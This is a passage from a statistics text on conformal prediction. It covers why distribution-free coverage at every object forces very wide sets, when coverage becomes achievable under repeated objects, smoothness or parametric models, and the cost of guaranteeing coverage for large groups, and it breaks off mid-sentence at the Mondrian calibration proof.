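A statistical test is a rule for deciding from data whether to reject a null hypothesis. Its *type I error* is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. Its *type II error* is the probability of not rejecting it when some stated alternative is true. The test's *power* against that alternative is 1 minus the type II error.

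Any prediction method can serve as a test. Given n training examples and one further example (x, y), the test rejects if y lies outside C(x). The null hypothesis is that the training examples are independent draws from some P, and that y is drawn from the conditional distribution of the label given x under P. A type I error is then a failure to cover y, so if the method has coverage of at least 1−α at every object for every distribution, the test has a type I error rate of at most α.

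Suppose now that all drops in blood pressure are between 0 and 100 mmHg. Fix a distribution P and a non-atom x₀ in its support. For the alternative, the training examples still come from P and the object is x₀, but y is uniform between 0 and 100, whatever the labels at x₀ are under P. For a given training set, y falls inside C(x₀) with probability equal to the length of C(x₀) divided by 100. Averaged over training sets, this gives

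type II error = (expected length of C(x₀)) / 100.

Short prediction sets would therefore make the test powerful. If C(x₀) were always 20 mmHg long, the test would detect the uniform label 80 percent of the time.

But a test with a type I error of at most α can't have power above α here. Let P₀ be the same as P except that labels at the single object x₀ are uniform between 0 and 100. Because x₀ has probability zero, it almost surely never occurs in the training data, so training sets from P₀ and P have exactly the same distribution. A patient with object x₀ has a uniform label under P₀. The alternative is therefore identical to one of the cases that the null hypothesis allows, namely the case in which P₀ is the true distribution. The test rejects in that case with probability at most α, so its type II error is at least 1−α and

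expected length of C(x₀) ≥ 100(1−α).

With α = 0.1, the set is at least 90 mmHg long on average, out of a possible 100.

Tibshirani and colleagues state this for any finite measure of size. If size is the number of labels, the expected size of the set is at least (1−α) times the total number of labels, as in Vovk's theorem. The last step of their proof uses a bound that Kraft published in 1955 and credited to Le Cam. By this bound, a test's power is at most α plus the total variation distance between the null hypothesis and the alternative, and that distance is zero here.

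Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved an early result of this kind. If we assume only that a distribution has a finite mean, no test of whether the mean is zero can have a type I error of at most α and power above α. A tiny chance of an enormous value can change the mean by any amount without showing up in most samples. Similarly, changing the distribution in a tiny region can change coverage at the objects inside it without showing up in most samples.

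When labels can be any number, there is no uniform distribution over all of them, so Tibshirani and colleagues apply the bound to the part of C(x₀) inside a finite window. For a window from −1,000 to 1,000 and α = 0.1, that part has an expected length of at least 1,800, which is 90% of the window's length. Since the window can be as wide as we like, the expected length of the whole set is infinite.

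Barber and colleagues also state the theorem in terms of infinite expected length. This is weaker than Vovk's conclusion, because a set can have infinite expected length even if its length is always finite. For example, its length could be 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possible length adds 1 to the expected length, which is therefore infinite.

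### Every object or almost every object

The testing proof changes the labels at a single object, x₀, while Vovk's proof changes them on a whole region. A single object is enough for Tibshirani and colleagues because they require coverage at *every* object in the support. Vovk requires it only at *almost every* object, so under his definition a method could fail at x₀ alone without breaking its guarantee for P₀. Tibshirani and colleagues mention this weaker requirement in a footnote and say that it would take slightly more sophisticated arguments.

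P doesn't determine the distribution of labels at a single non-atom, because that object has probability zero. To define coverage at every object, we must therefore also choose a label distribution for each object, and what coverage requires at x₀ depends on this choice.

The two requirements are equivalent if they must hold for all distributions, even though the requirement for every object looks stronger. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. It starts with any distribution P, any object x with probability zero under P, and any label y. It then defines a new distribution P′ that produces the example (x, y) with a small probability ε and otherwise produces a draw from P.

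Under P′, the object x is an atom with probability ε, and its label is always y. A guarantee for almost every object can't leave out an atom, so the method must include y in C(x) with probability at least 1−α under P′. The distance between P and P′ is at most ε for one example and at most nε for n examples. Under P, this gives

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α − nε.

Since ε can be as small as we like, the probability is at least 1−α.

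This holds for every label y and every object x that has probability zero under P, including objects outside the support of P. Coverage at x is the average of P(y ∈ C(x)) over the labels y that x can have, so it is at least 1−α whichever label distribution we specify for x. A method with coverage of at least 1−α at almost every object under every distribution therefore has that coverage at every object. For the same reason, we can replace "almost every" with "every" in the conclusion of Vovk's theorem.

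The result for single labels also implies that C(x) usually has infinite length when α is small. Take α = 0.05 and a window of length 10,000 on the number line. The method leaves out each label with probability at most 5 percent, so on average it leaves out at most 500 of the 10,000. If C(x) has a total length of 100 or less, it leaves out at least 9,900. By Markov's inequality, this happens with probability at most 500/9,900, or about 5.05 percent. As the window grows, this bound falls towards 5 percent. The same argument works for any finite length in place of 100, so C(x) has finite length with probability at most 5 percent.

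### How often a set can be short

An average length of 90 out of 100 doesn't rule out short sets altogether. With α = 0.1 and labels between 0 and 100, the set leaves out at most 10 mmHg on average. A set of length a or less leaves out at least 100 − a, so Markov's inequality gives

P(length of C(x) ≤ a) ≤ 10/(100 − a).

The probability that the set covers half of the range or less is therefore at most 20 percent, and the probability that it is 20 mmHg long or shorter is at most 12.5 percent. For a 95 percent target, the numerator is 5, so these limits are 10 percent and 6.25 percent.

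The clinic with 19 calibration patients gave every new patient an interval 18.8 mmHg wide. If its method had 95 percent coverage at every object for every distribution, the probability of a set that short would be at most 5/81.2, or 6.2 percent. The average length would be at least 95 mmHg.

### The trivial method is already optimal

The *trivial method* reaches these limits without using any data. It outputs the set of all possible labels with probability 1−α and the empty set otherwise, using a random number that is independent of the patient and the training data. Its coverage is exactly 1−α at every object under every distribution.

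For labels between 0 and 100 and α = 0.1, the trivial method's sets have an average length of 0.9 × 100 = 90. This equals the lower bound, so the bound cannot be raised. Vovk notes that the probability in his theorem cannot be raised either, because when labels can be any number, the trivial method gives an infinitely long set with probability exactly 1−α.

Other methods reach the bound too. Any method that leaves out each label with probability exactly 10 percent, independently of the patient and the data, has 90 percent coverage at every object and an average length of 90:

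| Method | What it reports | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | the full range with probability 90%, otherwise the empty set | 90 |
| Random half | the full range with probability 80%, otherwise the upper or lower half at random | 90 |
| Random gap | always the full range except a gap of 10 mmHg in a random position | 90 |

In the last method, a gap that runs past 100 continues from 0, so labels near the ends are left out as often as the others. The random half method also reaches the 20 percent limit for sets that cover half the range or less.

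These methods never report an obviously absurd guarantee, but none of them gives the doctor any information about the patient. The theorem allows a method with coverage at each object to use its data, but at non-atoms the data can't make the sets any smaller on average. Since the bound applies to each non-atom separately, a method can't give typical patients narrow intervals by giving unusual patients very wide ones.

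## Which assumptions the impossibility depends on

The impossibility theorem applies to non-atoms, to guarantees that hold for every distribution, and to finite samples. Useful intervals can have coverage at each object if objects repeat, if the distribution belongs to a restricted family, or if coverage only has to approach its target as the sample grows.

### Objects that repeat

Suppose a clinic records only whether each patient is a steady or variable responder. Both objects are atoms, so the clinic can calibrate on exact matches. For a steady responder, the half-width of the interval is the ⌈(1−α)(m+1)⌉-th smallest error among the m steady responders in the calibration set. The clinic does the same for variable responders.

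If the errors are normal, with standard deviation 3 mmHg for steady responders and 6 mmHg for variable ones, and the calibration set is large, the half-widths are 5.9 and 11.8 mmHg. Both groups then have 95 percent coverage. With the common half-width of 9.9 mmHg, coverage is 99.9 percent for steady responders and 90.1 percent for variable ones.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that exact matching gives object-conditional coverage when the data are exchangeable and the object takes finitely many values. If m calibration examples have object x and a new example also has object x, these m+1 examples are exchangeable, so the rank argument gives coverage of at least 1−α for every m.

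Vovk notes that a method can give narrow sets at an atom, which is an object with positive probability, by ignoring all examples with different objects. If a clinic records only weekly alcohol intake, patients who don't drink all share the value zero, so they could get useful intervals. The theorem still applies to patients who drink, because their intakes are non-atoms.

The difficulty is the amount of data. A finite 95 percent interval needs 19 exact matches, so K equally common object values need at least 19K calibration examples. Because the number of matches varies by chance, it takes about 27K examples before 95 percent of patients get a finite interval. If the clinic records yes/no features and every combination is equally common, each additional feature doubles K:

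| Yes/no features | Object values K | Examples for 19 of each value | Examples for finite intervals for 95% of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 608 | about 850 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 19,456 | about 27,300 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 19.9 million | about 28 million |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 20.4 billion | about 29 billion |

With 30 features, the clinic would need more patients than there are people.

Object-conditional coverage is almost as hard to guarantee at an object with very small positive probability as at one with probability zero. If an object has probability p, changing its labels changes the distribution of n examples by at most np in total variation distance. A method with coverage of at least 1−α at every object for every distribution must therefore include each possible label at this object with probability at least 1−α−np. With 1,000 examples, a 95 percent target and 20 yes/no features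 whose combinations are all equally likely, this lower bound is about 94.9 percent.

### The least-squares interval

Even if no object repeats, a method can have exact coverage at every object for a restricted family of distributions. In the Gaussian linear model, the label is xᵀβ plus normal noise, where β is an unknown list of d coefficients and the noise has the same standard deviation σ for every object. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the n training objects. Least squares gives estimated coefficients β̂, and the estimate σ̂ of the noise is the square root of the sum of squared errors divided by n−d. The textbook interval is

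xᵀβ̂ ± t·σ̂·√(1 + xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x)

where t is the 1−α/2 quantile of Student's t-distribution with n−d degrees of freedom.

The prediction error y − xᵀβ̂ has two independent sources. The new patient's noise has variance σ², and the error in the estimated coefficients contributes σ²·xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x. Dividing the prediction error by the square root of the total variance gives a standard normal variable. The clinic doesn't know σ, so it has to use the estimate σ̂ in the divisor, which is independent of the prediction error. The ratio then follows the t-distribution, whatever β, σ and the objects are. This makes it a pivot, a quantity whose distribution doesn't depend on the unknown parameters.

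Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the ratio has this distribution even when all the training objects and the new object are fixed, so coverage is exactly 1−α at every x. This coverage is an average over the training labels, so it can be lower for a particular clinic's training data.

Suppose a clinic fits a straight line in age to 20 patients with a mean age of 50, whose squared distances from that mean add up to 2,000. If σ̂ is 5 mmHg, the prediction interval's half-width is 10.8 mmHg at age 50 and 12.9 mmHg at age 80. Even if the clinic has never seen an 80-year-old, under the model every patient provides information about 80-year-olds, because all patients share the same line and noise distribution.

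The impossibility proof changes the labels only in a tiny region. The resulting distribution is not a Gaussian linear model, so the least-squares interval doesn't have to cover the labels in that region.

Lei and Wasserman stress that such intervals are valid only if the model is correct. For example, if half of the patients are steady responders with noise of 3 mmHg and the other half are variable responders with noise of 6 mmHg, σ̂ settles near 4.7 and the half-width near 9.3. Coverage is then 99.8 percent for steady responders and 87.9 percent for variable ones. The average is 93.8 percent, which is below even the marginal target that split conformal prediction would have met.

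### Local calibration when labels vary smoothly

A weaker assumption is that similar patients have similar label distributions. The clinic can then calibrate on patients similar to the new one.

Suppose the standard deviation of the errors rises steadily with body weight, from 3 mmHg at 50 kg to 6 mmHg at 110 kg, and all weights in this range are equally common. With a normal distribution of errors at each weight and enough data to find the right half-width for each range, coverage would be:

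| Range used for calibration | Patients in range, per 1,000 | Coverage at the lightest weight | Coverage at the heaviest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–110 kg | 1,000 | 99.8% | 87.2% |
| 70–80 kg | 167 | 96.3% | 93.6% |
| 74–76 kg | 33 | 95.3% | 94.7% |

A narrower range brings coverage closer to 95 percent at each weight but leaves fewer patients for calibration. As the sample grows, the clinic can shrink the range slowly enough that the number of patients in it still increases.

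Lei and Wasserman built a prediction band on this principle, calibrating it separately in small regions of the object space. They prove that the band is *asymptotically conditionally valid* under regularity conditions on the density, meaning that the largest excess of miscoverage over α, across all objects, converges to zero in probability as n grows. The band also approaches the oracle band at the best possible rate for a class of smooth distributions.

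This result is compatible with the theorem, as Vovk also notes. For each smooth distribution, coverage at every object gets close to the target as the sample grows. But the sample size needed depends on the distribution, and no sample size is large enough for all of them.

*Conformalized quantile regression*, which Romano and colleagues introduced in 2019, puts the local information into the model instead. It fits a model for the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the label given the object. For each calibration example, it computes the distance from the label to the nearer end of the range between these percentiles, counted as negative if the label is inside the range. It then moves both ends of every range outward by the k-th smallest of these values, or inward if that value is negative.

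The rank argument guarantees this method's marginal coverage no matter how poor the percentile estimates are. If the estimates converge to the true percentiles, coverage at each object also approaches 95 percent. But if the model gives steady and variable responders the same range, calibration cannot correct the difference in their coverage.

### How fast coverage approaches the target

Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, analyse many of these methods together. At a fixed object x, they bound the distance between coverage and 1−α, in either direction, by a constant times the sum of three errors:

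- *Score-estimation error* is the difference between the score the method computes and the ideal score it would compute with unlimited data.
- *Calibration error* comes from estimating the threshold with a finite calibration set.
- *Conditional mismatch* is the difference between the threshold that the method would use with unlimited data and the correct threshold at x.

With a common half-width, only the mismatch remains in large samples, as in the clinic with steady and variable responders.

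Min and colleagues give the following rates, ignoring logarithms. Here d is the number of numerical features, h is the width of the neighbourhood, and e is the error of the fitted percentile model:

| Method | Score-estimation error | Calibration error | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localized conformal prediction | 1/√(nhᵈ) + h | 1/√n | 0 |
| Randomly localized conformal prediction | 0 | 1/√(nhᵈ) | h |
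| Conformalized quantile regression | e | 1/√n | 0 |

Localized conformal prediction replaces each error with its estimated percentile among errors at nearby objects, then calibrates these percentiles. The randomly localized version draws a random point near the new object and gives more weight to calibration examples close to that point.

For both localized methods, the total error is of order 1/√(nhᵈ) + h. The best h makes the two terms equal, and the error then shrinks at a rate of n^(−1/(d+2)). Halving it takes 8 times as many examples with one feature and 4,096 times as many with ten. Conformalized quantile regression can converge faster, but only if the percentile model does.

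Besides independent draws, these rates require the ideal score to be bounded, its overall density to stay above a positive constant wherever scores can occur, and its distribution function at x not to be too steep. The score must also be stable when one example changes. The absolute values of normally distributed errors violate the first two conditions, but their percentiles satisfy both. The constant in the bound depends on x and on the unknown distribution, so a clinic cannot calculate the bound for a patient.

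A simpler method uses only the m calibration patients nearest to x. Bugni, Canay and Kim (2026), in *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics*, compare these patients' labels with an ideal sample of m independent labels from patients whose object is exactly x. Suppose m is 19 and the prediction for a patient who weighs 71 kg is a drop of 12 mmHg. The method finds the 19 calibration patients closest to 71 kg and measures how far each of their labels is from 12. If the largest distance is 8.1, the interval runs from 3.9 to 20.1. If the 19 labels were an ideal sample, coverage at 71 kg would be at least 95 percent.

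Given the distance r from x to the (m+1)-th nearest calibration patient, the labels of the m nearest patients are independent draws from the label distribution of patients within distance r. If the new label also came from that distribution, the rank argument would give coverage of at least 1−α. It comes from the distribution at x instead, so using neighbours lowers coverage by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions.

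Bugni and colleagues prove that this distance is at most of order r under their smoothness conditions. The density of the objects must be positive at x and change at most linearly nearby. The label distribution must be "differentiable in quadratic mean", which means that the square root of its density changes almost linearly as the object moves away from x. A region of radius r contains a number of patients proportional to nrᵈ, so the m-th neighbour is at a distance of order (m/n)^(1/d). This gives

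coverage at x ≥ 1−α − constant × (m/n)^(1/d).

The result also holds for objects at the edge of the population. The oldest patient's neighbours are all younger, so if response falls with age, their labels are too high on average. For a patient in the middle, the errors from older and younger neighbours partly cancel, and under stronger smoothness conditions the distance between the distributions is then of order r² instead of r.

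If the constants were 1, limiting the error to one percentage point would require these sample sizes:

| Numerical features | 19 nearest patients | Localized methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,900 | 1 million |
| 2 | 190,000 | 100 million |
| 3 | 19 million | 10 billion |
| 5 | 190 billion | 100 trillion |

The nearest-neighbour bound is smaller partly because it limits only undercoverage, while the bound for localized methods also limits overcoverage. Under either bound, smoothness alone gives little assurance about coverage for a patient described by a dozen measurements.

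### A PAC guarantee at each object

Split conformal prediction has a PAC guarantee for average coverage over patients. One might hope to avoid the theorem by asking for the same kind of guarantee at each object:

P(c(D, x) ≥ 1−α) ≥ 1−δ for every distribution and almost every object x.

Since c(D, x) is never negative, its average over training sets is at least 1−α times the probability that it reaches 1−α:

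mean over D of c(D, x) ≥ (1−α)(1−δ).

The method therefore has object-conditional coverage of at least (1−α)(1−δ), so the theorem applies with this lower target. For a 95/95 guarantee and numerical labels, prediction sets at non-atoms have infinite length with probability at least 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 percent.

For a method that isn't randomized, a direct argument raises this to 1−δ. Suppose C(x) has length at most L with probability above δ throughout some region of non-atoms. As in Vovk's proof, we can shrink the region and spread its labels over an interval much longer than L. Sets of length at most L still occur with probability above δ but now cover almost none of these labels, so the guarantee fails. With δ = 0, the sets have infinite length with probability 1, as in Lei and Wasserman's version of the theorem.

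Smoothness makes this guarantee approximately achievable. If we could draw 59 labels at x, using their largest error as the half-width would give a 95/95 guarantee at x. We can instead use the labels of the 59 examples nearest x. Whether coverage reaches 95 percent depends on all 59 labels together, so the added failure probability is limited by the distance between the joint distributions of the two sets of labels. Bugni and colleagues bound this distance by a constant times √m·(m/n)^(1/d), where m is the number of labels used, n is the number of examples and d is the number of features. With one feature and a constant of 1, about 45,000 examples keep the added failure probability below one percentage point.

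### Do only strange distributions cause trouble?

The theorem covers well-behaved distributions without atoms, even though its proofs use artificial ones. A method can't give narrow intervals for well-behaved data and reserve wide ones for the artificial cases, because no method can tell from the data which kind of distribution produced them. Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with two possible curves behind the same data points, one smooth and the other with a tall spike at x, where there are no data. Any method gives the same set at x in both cases.

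The impossibility still holds if we assume that the label distribution changes continuously with the object, because for any sample size there is a continuous spike so narrow that the sample almost always has no points in it. A finite-sample guarantee therefore needs a numerical limit on how quickly the label distribution can change.

Suppose the clinic knew that the total variation distance between two patients' label distributions is at most 0.01 per kilogram of difference in weight. If the 20th-nearest calibration patient is 1 kg away, an interval based on the 19 nearest has coverage of at least 94 percent. If the limit were 0.2 per kilogram, the guaranteed coverage would be only 75 percent.

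In Vovk's version of the theorem with a 95 percent target, at almost every non-atom, at least 95 percent of training sets give an infinitely long prediction set, so rare training sets don't explain the infinite lengths either.

### Whether to assume smoothness

It is hard to think of a medical reason why patients between 71.0000 and 71.0004 kg should respond differently from patients who weigh slightly more or less. If we don't assume that patients of nearly equal weight respond similarly, we guard against cases that few doctors would take seriously, but we cannot guarantee the coverage that the patient wants.

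The assumption also carries little risk if the method keeps a guarantee without it. Lei and Wasserman's band, conformalized quantile regression and randomly localized conformal prediction all have marginal coverage for every distribution. If labels do not vary smoothly, these methods lose only their approximate coverage at each object. Some local methods lack this guarantee. Min and colleagues show that weighting calibration examples by their closeness to the new object can leave a gap in marginal coverage. Drawing a random centre for the weights removes the gap.

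The main argument against relying on smoothness is that the data cannot confirm it. With 1,000 examples, a test that wrongly rejects smooth distributions at most 5 percent of the time would detect a spike affecting one patient in 100,000 at most 6 percent of the time. Barber and colleagues avoid smoothness assumptions and asymptotic arguments because they want guarantees that hold for every distribution at any sample size.

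Real data can also contain jumps. If a clinic gives a second drug to everyone aged 65 or over, the typical drop in blood pressure may change abruptly at that age. Calibrating a 64-year-old's interval on the nearest patients would mix two treatments. A clinic that knows the cut-off can calibrate only on patients on the same side, but it may not know about a cut-off that another hospital applied before referring patients to it.

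Local calibration is still worth using when it preserves marginal coverage, since it will often make coverage more even across patients. But the doctor should not present 95 percent coverage as guaranteed for any particular patient. Even if she is confident that responses vary smoothly, she can't say how far a patient's coverage might fall below 95 percent without knowing how quickly responses vary.

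## Coverage for every sufficiently large group

A doctor who can't promise 95 percent coverage to each patient might still promise it to every large group of patients. Barber and colleagues propose this as a compromise between marginal and object-conditional coverage. In their example, the intervals must cover at least 95 percent of outcomes in any group that makes up at least 10 percent of the population. No age band or combination of symptoms that large could then have poor coverage, although smaller groups might.

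A *group* G can be any set of objects, and π is the smallest group probability that the guarantee includes. For every distribution P and every group G with probability at least π, the method must satisfy

P(yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(xₙ₊₁) | xₙ₊₁ ∈ G) ≥ 1−α.

This probability averages over training data, the objects in G and their labels. If π = 1, G has to contain almost every object, so the condition is marginal coverage. Requiring the condition for every π above zero is equivalent to requiring object-conditional coverage. If coverage is below 1−α at every object in some set with positive probability, that set is a group whose average coverage is too low. Conversely, if coverage is at least 1−α at almost every object, its average over any group is also at least 1−α.

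Split conformal prediction meets the condition at π = 1, but no useful method meets it for all π above zero when the distribution of objects has no atoms. Barber and colleagues prove that, even for a value such as π = 0.1, a distribution-free method can do hardly any better than raise coverage for everyone, so slightly wider intervals where prediction is difficult are not enough.

### Raising coverage for everyone

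Any method with marginal coverage of at least 1−απ meets the condition. The misses inside a group G are some of the method's misses, so

P(miss and xₙ₊₁ ∈ G) ≤ P(miss) ≤ απ.

G has probability at least π, so dividing by that probability shows that the method misses at most a fraction α of the labels in G.

For α = 0.05 and π = 0.1, the required marginal coverage is 99.5 percent, so the intervals miss the true value for about 5 of every 1,000 patients. Even if all five belong to the same group of 100, coverage in that group is 95 percent. The guarantee is weaker for smaller groups. If patients under 25 make up 4 percent of the population, all five misses could be among 40 patients, so their coverage is at least 87.5 percent. For a group of 1 percent, coverage could be as low as 50 percent, and for a group of 0.5 percent or less, it could be zero.

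Split conformal prediction achieves 99.5 percent coverage by using the calibration score of rank ⌈0.995(n+1)⌉. Finite intervals then require at least 1/(απ) − 1 = 199 calibration patients, instead of the 19 required for 95 percent coverage.

Barber and colleagues also describe a randomised variant, with a parameter c between 0 and 1:

1. Construct a prediction set with marginal coverage of at least 1−cαπ.
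2. Report this set with probability (1−α)/(1−cα), and the empty set otherwise.

The set from step 1 covers at least 1−cα of the labels in any group of probability π or more, by the same argument as before. Multiplying this by the probability in step 2 gives coverage of at least 1−α in the group. With c = 1 the method never reports the empty set, and with c = 0 it is the trivial method. With c = 0.5 in the example, it reports a 99.75 percent set about 97.4 percent of the time.

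### The lower bound

Theorem 2 of the paper compares every possible method with this family. Let L_P(1−t) be the smallest average length that prediction sets can have if their marginal coverage under P is at least 1−t. A statistician may use full knowledge of P to construct these sets, so they don't have to work for any other distribution. If a method meets the group condition for every distribution, then for every P whose objects have no atoms,

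expected length of C(xₙ₊₁) ≥ inf over c in [0,1] of (1−α)/(1−cα) · L_P(1−cαπ)

where "inf" can be read as "the smallest value". L_P(1−cαπ) is the average length of the best possible set in step 1 of the randomised variant. The fraction is the probability of reporting that set, and the empty set adds no length. The product is therefore the average length of the randomised variant when someone who knows P carries out step 1.

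The choice of c can't make much difference when α is small, because the fraction is never below 1−α and L_P(1−cαπ) is never below L_P(1−απ). For α = 0.05 and π = 0.1, no method with the guarantee can produce sets that are on average more than 5 percent shorter than the shortest sets with 99.5 percent coverage under P.

Randomisation can help when the labels have a limited range. Suppose every patient's drop in blood pressure is uniformly distributed between 0 and 100 mmHg. The expression is then 99.5 for c = 1 and 95 for c = 0. An ordinary 95 percent interval also has length 95. With normally distributed errors, c = 1 gives the smallest value unless π is below about 0.0004.

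A real method doesn't know P, so its sets may be much longer than the lower bound. But Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that split conformal intervals can approach the optimal length if the model learns the true distribution well enough. For distributions that a model can learn this well, a clinic could get close to the lower bound by raising coverage for everyone.

The theorem requires that no single object has positive probability. If the clinic records only whether a patient is a steady or variable responder, calibrating the two kinds separately gives every group 95 percent coverage.

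### What the guarantee costs

Suppose the errors are normal with the same standard deviation for every patient. The shortest 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the prediction, and the shortest 99.5 percent interval extends 2.81. The guarantee for groups of 10 percent therefore makes the intervals 43 percent wider.

The cost is much higher if large errors are common. Student's t-distribution with 2 degrees of freedom is bell-shaped like the normal distribution, but the probability of an error larger than r falls only about as fast as 1/r². It has no finite standard deviation, so the widths below are in units of its scale. For α = 0.05:

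| Smallest group π | Marginal coverage needed | Minimum calibration set | Width, normal errors | Width, Student t errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 19 | 3.92 | 8.6 |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 39 | 4.48 | 12.4 |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 199 | 5.61 | 28.2 |
| 0.01 | 99.95% | 1,999 | 6.96 | 89.4 |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | 19,999 | 8.11 | 282.8 |

For π = 0.1, the Student t intervals are about 3.3 times as wide as ordinary 95 percent intervals. Each further tenfold reduction in π multiplies their width by about 3.2. With normal errors, each tenfold reduction adds less width than the one before, but the width still grows without limit as π approaches zero. This is consistent with the theorem on coverage at every object.

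These widths apply when the error distribution is known, which a very large calibration set would approximate. With 199 calibration patients, the half-width is the largest calibration error. It averages about 3.0 for normal errors, 6 percent more than the ideal 2.81, and about 25 for Student t errors, 77 percent more than the ideal 14.1.

### In what sense the solution is trivial

Angelopoulos and colleagues call this solution trivial because it only makes the method more conservative overall, without requiring it to adapt to how hard each prediction is. The trivial method is trivial in a different sense, because it gives the doctor no information about the patient. Intervals with 99.5 percent coverage are still centred on a prediction for that patient, and they can be narrow if the model is good.

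They can also differ in width between patients. Take the clinic where errors have a standard deviation of 3 mmHg for steady responders and 6 mmHg for variable ones, and suppose that it also records exact body weight, so that there are no atoms. Weight has no effect on the errors, but the clinic doesn't know that. With large samples, the widths in mmHg would be:

| Intervals | Steady | Variable | Average |
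|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for each patient, with P known | 11.8 | 23.5 | 17.6 |
| Shortest with 99.5% marginal coverage, with P known | 17.7 | 32.5 | 25.1 |
| 99.5% marginal, errors divided by their standard deviation | 16.8 | 33.7 | 25.3 |
| 99.5% marginal, one width for everyone | 30.9 | 30.9 | 30.9 |

The lower bound from Theorem 2 is 25.1 mmHg here. Split conformal prediction nearly reaches it if the clinic estimates the noise well and divides each error by that estimate. Using one width for everyone adds another 5.6 mmHg and gives 99.0 percent coverage for variable responders and almost 100 percent for steady ones, although the target was 95 percent.

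Barber and colleagues consider the solution unsatisfactory because 99.5 percent intervals are generally extremely wide. This is fair for Student t errors, but less so for normal ones. With normal errors and a standard deviation of 5 mmHg, the width grows from 19.6 to 28.1 mmHg, which a doctor might accept to guarantee coverage for every group of 10 percent. For groups of 0.1 percent, she would also need about 20,000 calibration patients.

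### Groups made of unusual outcomes

The clinic can't find out which patients belong to the badly covered group, even though 1,000 training patients include about 100 members of any group with probability 0.1. This difficulty differs from the one in the theorem on coverage at every object, which relies on regions so small that the training data usually miss them.

Barber and colleagues make this precise in a lemma. Suppose that a method meets the group condition for every distribution and that the objects have no atoms under P. Let B be any set of examples with probability at least π. Then

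P(yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(xₙ₊₁) | (xₙ₊₁, yₙ₊₁) ∈ B) ≥ 1−α.

The original condition concerns groups defined by their objects alone, but the lemma also lets B depend on the labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of normal errors with standard deviation 1 and the interval f(x) ± 1.96. This interval covers 95 percent of labels at every object, but none of the examples with errors above 1.96 in absolute value. For π = 0.1, let B contain the 10 percent of patients with the largest errors, which are those above 1.645. The interval covers only half of them, whereas a method with the distribution-free guarantee must cover 95 percent.

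The proof replaces the population with a very long list of patients:

1. Draw M examples from B and M from outside B. Because P has no atoms, all 2M objects on the list are different.
2. Let Q be a distribution that produces only examples from the list. With probability P(B) it picks one of the M examples in B, and otherwise one of the other M. Within each half of the list, all examples are equally likely.
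3. Let G be the set of the M objects whose examples lie in B. Each object on the list has only one label, so under Q a patient's object is in G exactly when the whole example is in B. G therefore has probability P(B), which is at least π.
4. The group condition holds for every distribution, including Q. The method therefore covers at least 1−α of the examples in B under Q.
5. If we average over all possible lists, n+1 draws from Q have the same distribution as n+1 draws from P unless a position on the list repeats. This happens with probability at most n(n+1)/(2M). As M grows, the probability goes to zero, and the coverage bound carries over to P.

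With 1,000 training patients and a billion examples in each half of the list, the probability of a repeat is at most 0.05 percent.

Under Q, a patient's exact weight determines the drop in blood pressure, with no noise. A clinic that has seen 1,000 patients with 1,000 different weights can't tell whether their responses vary at random or depend on the last few digits of their weight. If they depend on those digits, the patients with unusual responses form a group defined by weight, and the method has to cover 95 percent of that group. Since the clinic can't identify these weights, it has to widen the intervals for everyone.

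### From the lemma to the length of the sets

The rest of the proof is short for a method whose sets do not depend on the training data or on random numbers. Suppose the method misses a share m of examples under P. This share can't exceed π, because the missed examples would then form a set B with probability above π and zero coverage. Covered examples can therefore be added to the missed ones until the set has probability exactly π. The method misses a share m/π of this larger set, which is at most α by the lemma, so m is at most απ. The method therefore has marginal coverage of at least 1−απ, and its average length is at least L_P(1−απ).

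Most methods use training data, so a label may belong to C(x) for some training sets and not for others. Let p(x, y) be the probability that C(x) contains y. For each level t between 0 and 1, let C_t(x) be the set of labels with p(x, y) ≥ t. For a given P, these sets are fixed, and the expected length of C(x) is the average length of C_t(x) over all levels t. If C_t misses a share α_t of examples, its average length is at least L_P(1−α_t).

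Now let B be the share π of examples with the lowest values of p, and let p* be the highest value of p in B. By the lemma, p averages at least 1−α over B, so p* is at least 1−α too. Every example that C_t misses at a level t up to p* lies in B. Averaging over these levels gives

average of α_t = π(1 − (mean of p over B)/p*) ≤ π(1 − (1−α)/p*).

Choose c so that p* = (1−α)/(1−cα). The right-hand side is then cαπ.

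L_P is convex because choosing between two methods by a coin toss averages both their coverage and their length. The average of L_P(1−α_t) over the levels up to p* is therefore at least L_P(1−cαπ). These levels make up a share p* of all levels, so the expected length is at least p*·L_P(1−cαπ). This is the expression in Theorem 2 for this value of c, so the expected length is also at least the smallest value of that expression over all c.

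### Which groups matter to a patient

*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites the result as evidence that conditional inference remains difficult even with relaxed targets, and mentions similar impossibility results for the mean and median label at a given object. Barber and colleagues leave open whether π could instead depend on the distribution, so that a method would guarantee coverage for small groups when P is well behaved and only marginal coverage otherwise.

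The members of the group in the proof can have any weight and may have nothing in common except an unusual response. Barber and colleagues argue that a patient would usually care about coverage among people similar to him, not among arbitrary collections of dissimilar people. They therefore also study guarantees for a restricted class of groups, which can allow much shorter intervals.

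## Coverage for groups chosen in advance

A clinic that must guarantee coverage in every large group has to widen everyone's intervals, because it can't tell which groups need the extra width. If it names the groups before it sees the calibration data, it can measure the errors in each one directly and use them to guarantee coverage in every named group without assumptions about the distribution. The extra width this requires depends mainly on how many groups there are and whether they overlap.

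### Separate calibration in each cell

In the simplest case, every patient belongs to exactly one group, or *cell*, such as women aged 40 to 60. *Mondrian conformal prediction* calibrates each cell separately. For a new patient in a cell with m calibration examples, the prediction interval's half-width is the ⌈(1−α)(m+1)⌉-th smallest of the m errors on those examples.

The proof is the same as for patients with identical objects. Once we fix which examples belong to which cell, the m+1 examples in the new patient's cell are exchangeable, so the rank argument gives

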